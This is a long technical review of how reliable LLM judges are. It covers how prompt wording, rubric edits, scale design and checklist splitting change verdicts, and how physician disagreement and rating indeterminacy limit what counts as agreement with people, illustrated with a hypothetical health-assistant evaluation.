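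The researchers tested whether prompts that are closer in meaning produce verdicts that agree more often. They scored the similarity of each pair of prompts using a model that converts sentences into vectors. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, nearly all the pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.95, which left little variation for a correlation to detect. The result shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee matching verdicts, but not that a loose paraphrase is as safe as a close one.

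None of the visible features tested in the paraphrases, such as whether the prompt gave the judge a role and how it described the output, consistently raised agreement across models. No version was the best everywhere. On three datasets with human grades, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of five, but the versions' correlations with those grades differed by at most 0.02, so the ranking means little.

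The amount of disagreement is less clear because Subasic and colleagues report two different figures. They treated the five prompts as five raters and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It averaged 0.40 in their main table, but they give it as 0.24 elsewhere. Five runs of an identical prompt averaged 0.89, and ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

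Some of the gap may come from differences in meaning. One paraphrase replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", and a dense reply about drug interactions could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. The kappa paradox may also lower the figure, since most replies are probably understandable. The human comparison suggests that neither problem explains the whole gap, because people were given the same instructions. However, they graded only a sample of 650 items.

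Rankings can be stable even when individual verdicts are not. When the judges graded short answers to factual questions, 43.3% of the four tested models' rank positions changed between prompts, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. The individual verdicts would suggest the reverse, since agreement was generally higher for factual correctness than for open-ended quality. A ranking also depends on how far apart the models are, which can't be determined from the judge prompt.

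Subasic and colleagues had more success predicting which individual verdicts were unstable. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on about 370,000 examples to predict from the prompt and the text whether the original prompt's verdict would match the majority verdict across all five versions of the prompt. It correctly identified 85.1% of the verdicts that didn't match and 69.4% of those that did. On a set of judge prompts absent from its training, it identified 66.2% of the matching verdicts. When the researchers just asked a Llama model to make the same prediction, its balanced accuracy was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing.

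So the effect of a prompt's wording can be partly predicted, but training the predictor took a huge number of test runs, and it only identifies verdicts that are likely to change. A developer can't use it to predict which of two wordings will make the judge pass more replies.

Results from question answering are similar. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a reworded trivia question correctly. Trained classifiers were right about 66% of the time on one dataset, while models asked to assess themselves were right 47% to 52% of the time.

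### Order, length and formatting

Some features of a judge's input, such as reply order in pairwise judging, have more regular effects. GPT-4o mini favoured the reply labelled A, which Yagubyan describes as the one shown first, on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o mini had written the A replies, so it may have been favouring its own work. A developer can account for a preference for one position without predicting its size by showing each pair in both orders. JudgeSense does this, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50%.

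Length is harder to handle because people also tend to prefer long replies. In the MT-Bench human comparisons that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered using, annotators chose the longer reply about 70% of the time. To keep a judge from scoring well by favoring length alone, the researchers selected equal numbers of pairs where annotators chose the longer reply and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

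The numbers on a rating scale can affect a judge's ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models rate how toxic sentences were. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models rated the sentences an average of 0.31 points too high, after conversion to a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the models treated 0 as "neutral" when it was supposed to be the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced this error.

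The effects of layout, such as line breaks or how a prompt labels the options, are less consistent. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work that found no format was consistently best across models. That work concerned models answering questions rather than judging, but it gives developers little reason to assume a layout that suits one judge will suit another.

### Why the changes are hard to foresee

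The simplest explanation is that many verdicts are close calls. Suppose a new wording raises the log-odds of a pass by 0.5 for every reply. At temperature zero, a reply whose chance of passing rises from 95% to 97% keeps its verdict, but one whose chance rises from 45% to 57% changes from fail to pass. To predict which verdicts will change, the developer would have to know both the effect of the wording and how close each reply was to the boundary, and can't learn either from a one-word verdict.

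Researchers have tested this explanation, with mixed results. Yagubyan found that the second template caused the most trouble on questions where the judge already wavered, though on only ten questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort to judge whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct. All 60 agreed on 429 answers. Changing the level of detail in the prompt switched 2.5% of verdicts overall but 17.5% on the 47 answers they classed as ambiguous. The higher rate is not strong support for the explanation, because they defined an ambiguous answer as one on which fewer than 90% of the same combinations agreed, so those answers were bound to have more switches.

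The safety study *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives evidence against the explanation, at least in its simplest form. Judges were no more sensitive to a rewritten rubric on ambiguous cases than on clear ones. Cases that people find ambiguous may not be close calls for a particular model. If so, a developer can't tell which replies are vulnerable to a change in wording just by reading them.

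Another explanation is that wording shifts the judge's threshold, which is how much of a property a text needs to pass. For example, a judge might require an explicit statement of doubt under "states its own doubts" but accept a "perhaps" under "says what it is unsure of". Good evidence shows that judges respond when a prompt explicitly changes the threshold. In the safety study, switching from a strict rubric to a lenient one changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe.

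More detailed instructions can also move the threshold in a fairly regular way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the judges' mistakes with a minimal prompt but 52.4% with a long one, and nine of the ten models became stricter. Accuracy hardly changed and averaged 96.5% across all the combinations, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift. These edits changed the content of the instructions, though. A paraphrase might shift the threshold in the same way, but this remains a conjecture, which Bellibatlu and colleagues list among the possibilities their benchmark can't rule out.

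The same wording may affect each model differently. Subasic and colleagues tested this fairly directly and found no feature of a prompt that helped consistently across models. Their judges also differed in which criteria were sensitive to rewording. Kimi K2.5 had a kappa of 0.55 when it graded whether a dialogue reply was interesting and 0.15 when it graded whether one was understandable, while GPT-OSS-120B had kappas of 0.15 and 0.60. Experience with one judge or criterion is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a wording will affect another.

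Bellibatlu and colleagues also suggest that a model may handle one phrasing better because it was more common in training or because the model splits it into different tokens. Nobody has tested this for their prompts. They measured how the wordings differed in where the judged text appears and how hard the instructions are to read, but could not isolate the effect of either. Each item appeared with only one pair of templates, so a template that looked unstable might just have been used with harder items.

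### Estimating the risk of a single verdict

If nobody can predict the effect of a wording, a developer can at least try to identify the verdicts that deserve a second look. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, do this for panels of judges that choose between two answers, A and B. They start from the probability that each judge assigns to A and fit a model of its log-odds:

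log-odds of A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + random error

Here qᵢ is the panel's underlying preference on item i, aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards A. The last two terms describe the effect of a change in conditions c, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric; δ꜀ is the effect all judges share, and κⱼ꜀ is the extra effect on judge j.

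The method then calculates three warning signs for each item. U is high when the panel as a whole is undecided. C is high when individual judges are unsure or depart from what the rest of the panel would predict. S is high when the fitted effects of changed conditions would move the probabilities a lot. Each becomes a percentile, z, by comparison with other items, and the overall risk is

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

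One item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of about 0.79. The panel had voted three to two for the wrong answer on that item. Calculating the risk doesn't require human labels, although the researchers used them afterwards to check whether risky verdicts were wrong more often.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong about 27% of the time, but only 14.7% of the time in the half that the new score rated lowest in risk. The best simpler method, which uses only the panel's average probability, had an error rate of 17.4% in its own lowest-risk half. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct verdict, the new score gives the wrong one the higher risk about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the simpler method. The new score is useful for deciding which verdicts people should review first, but roughly one in seven verdicts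 in its lowest-risk half is still wrong.

The method can also flag mistakes that a vote would miss. In one comparison of chatbot replies, every judge on the panel chose A, but the human label was B. The item's risk was 0.967, mainly because its sensitivity to changed conditions was among the highest in the dataset.

For the health assistant, the changes in conditions would have to include rewordings of the uncertainty criterion. Ba and colleagues used swapped answers and altered rubrics, and two of their five benchmarks had no changed conditions. The calculation of S also applies each condition's typical effect to every item, so it will miss a reply whose score is unusually affected by a particular phrase. To find those replies, the developer still has to run the judge with the other wording.

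## Whether better rubrics bring judges closer to people

When a judge's verdicts differ from the clinician's, the developer usually rewrites the rubric, for example by defining the criterion more fully, adding graded examples, splitting the criterion into yes-or-no items, or sending each item to the judge in its own request. But Murugadoss and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 Turbo a full rubric brought its scores hardly any closer to people's than giving it only the criterion's name. An edit can also make a judge more consistent without bringing its scores closer to people's, so researchers have to measure consistency and agreement with people separately.

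### Adding examples and context

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several edits on two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their main material was school essays from three writing tasks, which people had graded on 13 criteria in all. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at pairs of essays. Leaving ties aside,

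τ = (pairs that judge and human put in the same order − pairs they put in opposite orders) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The original rubrics were written for human graders. The edited versions added some context about the grading and three example essays, with high, medium and low scores. In both cases the judge graded each criterion in a separate request. These are some of the values of τ:

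| Writing task and criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay, word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Persuasive essay, organization | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Persuasive essay, conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
| First essay about a text, content | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Second essay about a text, content | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.680 | 0.694 |

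The same edit to the word-choice rubric raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.102 and lowered Llama's by 0.040. GPT-4o's agreement rose significantly on all 13 criteria, by an average of 0.052. Llama's rose significantly on two criteria, fell significantly on three and did not clearly change on the other eight, for an average change of −0.005.

Llama started ahead of GPT-4o on word choice, and the edit raised GPT-4o to roughly Llama's starting level. Perhaps the examples gave GPT-4o a standard that Llama was already using, but nobody has tested this. Huynh and colleagues also added the context and the examples together, so we can't tell from their results which made the difference.

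On the persuasive essays, the edit raised the agreement between Llama's overall scores and its scores on the separate criteria from 0.685 to 0.711, but lowered its agreement with human graders on three of the five criteria. A developer who checked only whether Llama's scores were consistent with each other would have kept the edit.

Examples seem to need to match the question being judged. Huynh and colleagues also used InfoBench, a set of 50 instructions with replies from five models. People had answered yes-or-no questions about the replies, such as whether every item in a list has a description. The examples came from other instructions, so they illustrated different questions. Adding them changed τ from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama, and neither change was significant. For the health assistant, this suggests choosing examples that the clinician graded for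 uncertainty, preferably on similar medical questions.

Agreement among the human graders made more difference than any of these edits. When GPT-4o gave the InfoBench replies an overall score, τ was 0.792 where all three graders gave the same score, 0.559 where two did and 0.220 where all three differed. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because three different whole-number scores from 1 to 5 always average between 2 and 4, which leaves less variation for the judge to match. Still, editing the rubric is unlikely to help much on replies that people disagree about.

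### Judging each item in a separate request

Asking about every item at once is cheaper, but it gave much worse results on InfoBench. With all the questions in one request, τ was 0.167 for GPT-4o and 0.166 for Llama, compared with 0.464 and 0.445 when each question had its own request. The judges had a strong tendency to answer "yes" when they answered all the questions together.

The results were less consistent for the essays. Separate requests significantly improved Llama's agreement with people on 11 of the 13 criteria and never significantly reduced it. For GPT-4o, they improved agreement on six criteria and reduced it on four.

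One reason to score criteria separately is to reduce the *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression of a text influences every score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited 12 judges on 2,377 essays and found that scoring each quality in its own request halved the effect. But the audit found no credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human graders. If human scores also show the effect, a judge without it could be more accurate but agree less with people.

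The benefit may also be smaller for newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran its LLM judges both ways and reached the same main conclusions about how they compare with decision models.

### One overall score or many items

Splitting a criterion into items can help people understand a verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a single number doesn't explain the verdict or show what went wrong. Whether items also bring the final score closer to people's scores depends partly on how a program combines them.

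At first sight, Huynh and colleagues' InfoBench results favor an overall score, since GPT-4o's τ was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate items. These two numbers are not comparable, though. The human labels for items are only yes or no, while the judge's scores are weighted averages of probabilities and rarely tie. If people answer yes to a share p of the items, the version of τ that corrects for ties can't exceed

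√(2p(1 − p))

This is at most 0.71, so even a judge that ranked every "yes" above every "no" would fall well short of 1.

A fairer comparison uses the same human scores for both kinds of judging. GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers had a τ of 0.474 with people's overall scores, still below the 0.536 for its own overall score. Llama's figures were 0.421 and 0.470. Huynh and colleagues did not test whether these gaps could be due to chance. They attribute them to the share of "yes" answers counting every item equally, whereas people care about some items more than others.

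The essays show how much the combining rule can matter. Under the rule used for them, one essay ranked above another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. For the persuasive essays, this reduced GPT-4o's τ with people's overall scores from 0.437 to 0.279. People were told to ignore spelling and grammar when giving overall scores, but "conventions" was one of the criteria. A well-argued essay with poor spelling could therefore never rank above a weaker one with better spelling, however well the judge graded each criterion.

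Splitting an item can change scores even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the health assistant's rubric gives 6 points to a reply that does at least one of three things: identifies the doubtful claim, gives the reason for the doubt, or says what would resolve it. A reply that only identifies the claim gets all 6 points. If the developer splits the item into three items worth 2 points each, the same reply gets 2. If the original item had required all three, splitting it would raise the reply's score from 0 to 2.

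Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split rubric items that list several criteria into separate items. They used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with rubrics by physicians. Splitting the "at least one" items lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them, depending on the grader and the model being graded. Splitting the "all of" items raised scores. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the change matters more for a pass mark than for a comparison of models. No clinician judged which version was better. The original items may be what the physicians meant, and splitting an item is a mistake if, for example, any one of three warnings is enough to keep a patient safe.

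A developer can also have a model write the items. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tried six ways of generating checklists with eight judges. When the judges compared two replies, having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight, but no single method was best for every judge. Using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts differed helped in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method when judges compared replies, and in none when they scored single replies.

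Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time, using a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In the checklists that had moved its scores away from people's, about 40% of the items contributed to the problem, though usually only a little. The researchers read a sample of these harmful items and considered more than 85% usable. Reading a checklist therefore won't reveal which items reduce agreement with people, because most of them look reasonable.

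How well judges handle single items also varies a lot by subject. Xie and colleagues found good agreement on steps in mathematics problems. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which graded students' written answers in economics and medical education, replacing one human grader with the best model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But when experts graded research plans for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with only 22% to 49% of the experts' decisions that a plan satisfied an item, compared with 89% to 98% of their decisions that it did not. The study suggests that the judges were stricter about partly satisfied items. A definition could address this by stating how much of an item a reply has to satisfy.

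### Rewriting the clauses that judges disagree about

A developer without graded replies might look for unclear wording by running several judges and seeing where they disagree. Han and Kim tested this idea with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, served as editor and split each rubric into clauses. On a development set, every judge said whether each text met each clause, and a program counted how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, using the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it attached examples that all the judges had passed or all had failed.

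Almost any edit might help, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses, following the same instructions. They also chose their main comparisons before running the evaluation, and counted a change in agreement among the judges only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

The table shows how rewriting the original rubric's disputed clauses changed agreement. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement between judges and people is measured by Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench, and Spearman's correlation for USR, a set of dialogue replies.

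| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, the judges' agreement with each other improved by 0.074 over the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their agreement with the experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely.

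No change on the other two datasets met the preset criteria. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the graded replies. The drop of 0.023 on HealthBench was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Agreement with people was higher in the control, where the undisputed clauses were rewritten, on all three datasets, but the differences were all small enough to be chance. On SummEval, for example, agreement was 0.516 in the control against 0.494.

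Suppose a reply begins "I'm not certain, but" and makes a doubtful claim three paragraphs later. Three judges accept the opening as a statement of uncertainty about that claim, and two don't. The editor rewrites the rubric clause to say that it counts, and now all five agree. If the clinician thinks it doesn't count, the two judges who agreed with the clinician no longer do. The editor didn't know the clinician's view, and consensus among judges can mislead when they share a misreading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

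Less targeted edits also did little. Having the editor rewrite the whole rubric once changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. When the original rubric was shown as a list of clauses, τ on SummEval fell by 0.021, with an interval that included zero.

### Retests of the G-Eval and HealthBench prompts

Another option is to borrow a prompt that has worked elsewhere, such as one of G-Eval's, though later tests do not show that every part of those prompts helps.

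Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested G-Eval's model-written evaluation steps with GPT-3.5. On SummEval, adding the steps raised the Pearson correlation with human grades for three qualities, including coherence (from 0.344 to 0.450), but lowered it for fluency (from 0.361 to 0.319). On Topical-Chat, the steps brought no significant gain, and the correlation fell for groundedness, which is whether a reply uses the fact it was given. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) instead added the steps and definitions given to SummEval's human graders, but this mostly failed to raise agreement.

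Asking the model to explain its score helped much more. G-Eval tells the judge to output only a number. When Chiang and Lee dropped the steps and asked GPT-3.5 to analyse the summary before scoring it, the correlation for coherence reached 0.635. It also rose, to 0.557, when the model gave its score first and explained it afterwards. That explanation came too late to affect the score, so the request to explain must have changed how the model scored.

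Han and Kim ran G-Eval's prompts on their five newer judges, without the probability weighting. The judges' agreement with SummEval's experts was 0.506, compared with 0.501 using the dataset's own annotation guidelines, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges agreed with each other less with G-Eval's prompts than with any of the other five versions Han and Kim tried.

The official HealthBench grading prompt scored lowest of the six versions, with a macro-F1 of 0.619 against the majority verdict of physicians. The benchmark's ordinary guidelines with a request for just a verdict scored 0.681. The confidence interval for the difference, from −0.088 to −0.035, excludes zero, although Han and Kim had not planned this comparison. The official prompt asks for an explanation as well as a verdict. Chiang and Lee had advised always asking for an explanation, but this result shows that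 the advice does not hold for every prompt and judge.

One of HealthBench's criteria is met only if a reply does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. It wrote a correct explanation of why the reply should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Han and Kim did not measure how much such reversals contributed to the low score, but a developer can avoid some of them by wording each criterion so that "met" means the reply did what the criterion describes.

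Despite these results, models can agree with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B reached a macro-F1 of 0.698 against individual physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found the opposite order on 52 HealthBench conversations, with 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders and 0.728 for the physicians. The graders scored similarly in both studies, and most of the difference comes from how well the physicians agreed on each set. Developers therefore can't choose a prompt by comparing scores from different studies, and have to test the prompts on the same replies and labels.

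### Treating prompts like exam questions

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied rubric edits using item response theory, much as Schmidt and colleagues did with search results. The method treats grading like an exam, with each reply as a student and each version of the judge prompt as a question. The versions were the original prompt and copies with typos, extra line breaks or a few words swapped for synonyms.

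The formula has the same form as theirs, but it gives the probability that a reply reaches a particular score. θ is the reply's underlying quality according to this judge, and it stays the same across versions of the prompt. Each version has its own value for how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones, and a separate difficulty for each score.

Choi and colleagues calculated two figures from this model. For *prompt consistency*, they took the replies that received the same score, measured how much their estimated quality varied, and checked how far this spread changed from one version of the prompt to another. Lower is better, and they treated a variation of up to 0.10 as acceptable. The other figure, *marginal reliability*, is

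ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

A ρ of 0.7, their minimum, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between replies and 30% is measurement error.

They then tested prompt edits on dialogue replies with seven judges. The original prompt defined naturalness in one sentence, as whether a response is something a person would naturally say. The detailed version added what to consider, such as phrasing and tone, and what should lower the score. Detailed definitions improved prompt consistency for most combinations of judge and criterion. For naturalness, GPT-4o's variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's variation further, to 0.01, but made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria.

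Changing the scale mainly affected reliability. Across the judges, ρ for naturalness ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points and from 0.91 to 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent gain over five. The three-point prompt was an imperfect baseline, because its text asks for a score from 1 to 5 in one line and from 1 to 3 in another. A finer scale also gives the model more information about each reply, so ρ can rise even if people would not recognise the extra distinctions.

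The researchers compared judges with human graders only for the original prompts, so this test of edits did not measure agreement with people. Because θ comes from the judge's own scores, a high ρ is evidence of reliability but not of validity. The results support detailed definitions and five-point scales only as ways to get steadier measurements.

### Which edits to try

When a judge answers a list of yes-or-no items, the best-supported change is to send each item in a separate request. This could help a great deal if the judge tends to mark every item in a batch "yes", and the developer can check by running both versions on the same replies.

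Graded examples are also worth trying if they come from the clinician and concern the same question. A fuller definition should make clear how to grade the cases on which the clinician and the judge have disagreed. There is little reason to expect the judge to agree more with people if a model rewrites the rubric without human labels.

Each of these edits still needs a test on the judge that will use it, because its effect depends on how that judge was already scoring. Examples can correct one judge's standard and disturb another's, and the rubric's text doesn't show which will happen. A new version of a model may also need a new test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies on identical rubrics. In all five, the newer model was significantly stricter or more lenient, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

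## What a customised judge should agree with

To measure a judge's agreement with people, a developer needs people's verdicts. Researchers have already published thousands of verdicts on common qualities such as fluency, but none exist for "the reply says what it is unsure of", with its rule about disclaimers, until the developer asks someone to grade replies. The developer also has to decide whose verdicts to use. The person who wrote the criterion may still be working out what it means, and two clinicians may grade the same reply differently. Other LLM judges are cheap to use, but they may make the same mistakes as the judge being tested.

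### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool to help developers write automatic checks and compare the results with their own grades. The developer starts with a prompt and a set of a model's outputs from it. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for each criterion. Some are short programs, such as word counters, and others are prompts for an LLM judge.

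While the tool runs these candidates, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidates suggest are bad and outputs that look fine, so that it collects both kinds of grade. For each criterion, it then keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's grades. It measures the match with two numbers:

coverage = bad outputs that at least one grader fails / all bad outputs

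false failure rate = good outputs that at least one grader fails / all good outputs

The overall alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. A grader that fails everything or fails nothing scores zero.

In one test, the researchers graded 100 product descriptions and considered 49 of them bad. EvalGen used 16 of those grades and four criteria the researchers had approved to choose four graders. Together, the graders caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. An automatic tool that chose its own criteria used nine graders, caught only about 24 of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed good ones at the same rate. On 84 medical summaries, both tools caught only a third of the bad ones.

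Nine practitioners then spent up to 40 minutes each using EvalGen to check a model that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with previous ones.

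Participants also discovered that they meant different things by the same words. They all wanted no hashtags in the output, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the # character and therefore matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues call these changes *criteria drift*. They conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before grading outputs. They also suggest that criteria may never fully settle, much as courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

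The study supports the first conclusion better than the second. Forty minutes on a task the researchers chose is too short to show whether people eventually stop changing their criteria. But a brief round of grading may not be enough to settle them. Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them still changed the criteria later. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

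Some of the changes also give a developer a reason to hold the criterion constant. Deciding whether Nike counts fills a gap in the wording, and the answer can then apply to every output. Relaxing "all" to "most" lowers the standard to fit what the model produces. If the clinician relaxed the uncertainty criterion because the health assistant's replies rarely mention uncertainty, the pass rate would rise without any reply getting better. To compare this month's assistant with last month's, a developer has to grade both by the same criterion.

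Criteria drift is therefore a good reason to grade a varied set of replies before fixing the criterion, and to revisit it when the assistant starts to fail in new ways, but it doesn't show that fixing a criterion is a mistake. After each change, the clinician has to regrade the earlier replies. Otherwise the human labels mix two versions of the criterion, and even a judge that applied the latest version perfectly would disagree with some of them.

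### How often physicians disagree

Competent people may apply the same criterion differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measures this using HealthBench's physician grades. Physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, and they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. If they had graded at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases, so their actual disagreement was lower than chance, but not by a wide margin.

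This limits how well any judge can do, because when two physicians split, a judge can match only one of them. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so even an ideal judge would match only about 89% of the individual grades. Borgohain and Mariathas think disagreement among physicians is the main reason that GPT-4.1 has a macro-F1 of only 0.709 as HealthBench's grader. That seems too generous to the grader, because a judge that got every unanimous case right and passed every split one would score roughly 0.80 with all criteria pooled.

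Dropping unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the grades of the seven physicians who deviated most, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to individual cases and includes real differences in the quality of replies as well as disagreement about that quality.

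For the health assistant's developer, some of the details are encouraging. Physicians split on 19.2% of cases about hedging, the lowest rate of the seven groups of criteria, compared with 30.0% for whether a reply asks for the context it needs. Medical uncertainty itself did not seem to cause disagreement. Other physicians had tagged many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

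| Kind of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

"Is ibuprofen safe with my tablets?" belongs in the last row, because the person hasn't said which tablets. The developer should keep such questions in the test, since the public will keep asking them, but the criterion can specify what a reply should do when information is missing. This would probably settle only a small part of the disagreement, because the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

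Some of the disagreement may also come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so this can't be measured from the HealthBench data. In an older study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. If physicians grading replies are similarly inconsistent, some of their disagreements don't reflect a lasting difference of opinion.

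Averaging experts' scores does not resolve their disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point did so because the answer left out the decisive provision, while the one who gave 7 accepted that the provision was implicit. Three LLM judges gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. These scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but none of the examiners gave a score near that average. Claude 4.6 Opus gave 5.5 even though it identified the same omission as the strictest examiner.

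### More than one defensible verdict

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their tablets, and the assistant replies, "Ibuprofen is usually fine, but some medicines interact with it." Ten clinicians grade how the reply handles uncertainty. Six pass it because the warning about interactions is right next to the claim. Four fail it because it leaves out that the answer depends on which tablets the person takes. Most validation studies would record the majority label, PASS, and discard the split.

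The developer then runs three judges ten times each on this reply:

| Judge | Passes in ten runs | Most common verdict | Matches the majority label? | Distance from the clinicians' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | PASS | Yes | 40 points |
| B | 6 | PASS | Yes | 0 points |
| C | 4 | FAIL | No | 20 points |

C's verdicts are closer to the clinicians' than A's are, but scoring against the majority label rates A as highly as B and marks C wrong. This would hardly matter if clinicians disagreed on only one reply in the test set, but physicians split on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases.

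*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the 6-to-4 split doesn't show whether a single clinician thinks both verdicts are reasonable, which can happen when the criterion is vague or the question lacks context. The paper calls this *rating indeterminacy*. A form that allows only one answer forces the clinician to pick, and different people may pick differently. The alternative is to ask each clinician for a *response set*, meaning every verdict they would accept.

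Two quite different groups of clinicians could produce the same 6-to-4 vote:

| | Chose PASS | Chose FAIL | Would accept PASS | Would accept FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinician is sure | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Those who chose PASS would also accept FAIL | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If the developer wants to block any reply that at least half the clinicians could reasonably fail, the assistant should send this reply in the first case and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced choices alone can't show which case applies unless raters have instructions for what to do when both answers seem right.

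They recommend comparing the judge's response sets with people's. For each possible verdict k, let Hₖ be the share of people who would accept it and Jₖ the share of the judge's runs that accept it. The error on one reply is

error = Σ (Jₖ − Hₖ)²

In the second case, H is 0.6 for PASS and 1.0 for FAIL. A judge that always accepts only PASS has an error of 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, even though it matches the majority label.

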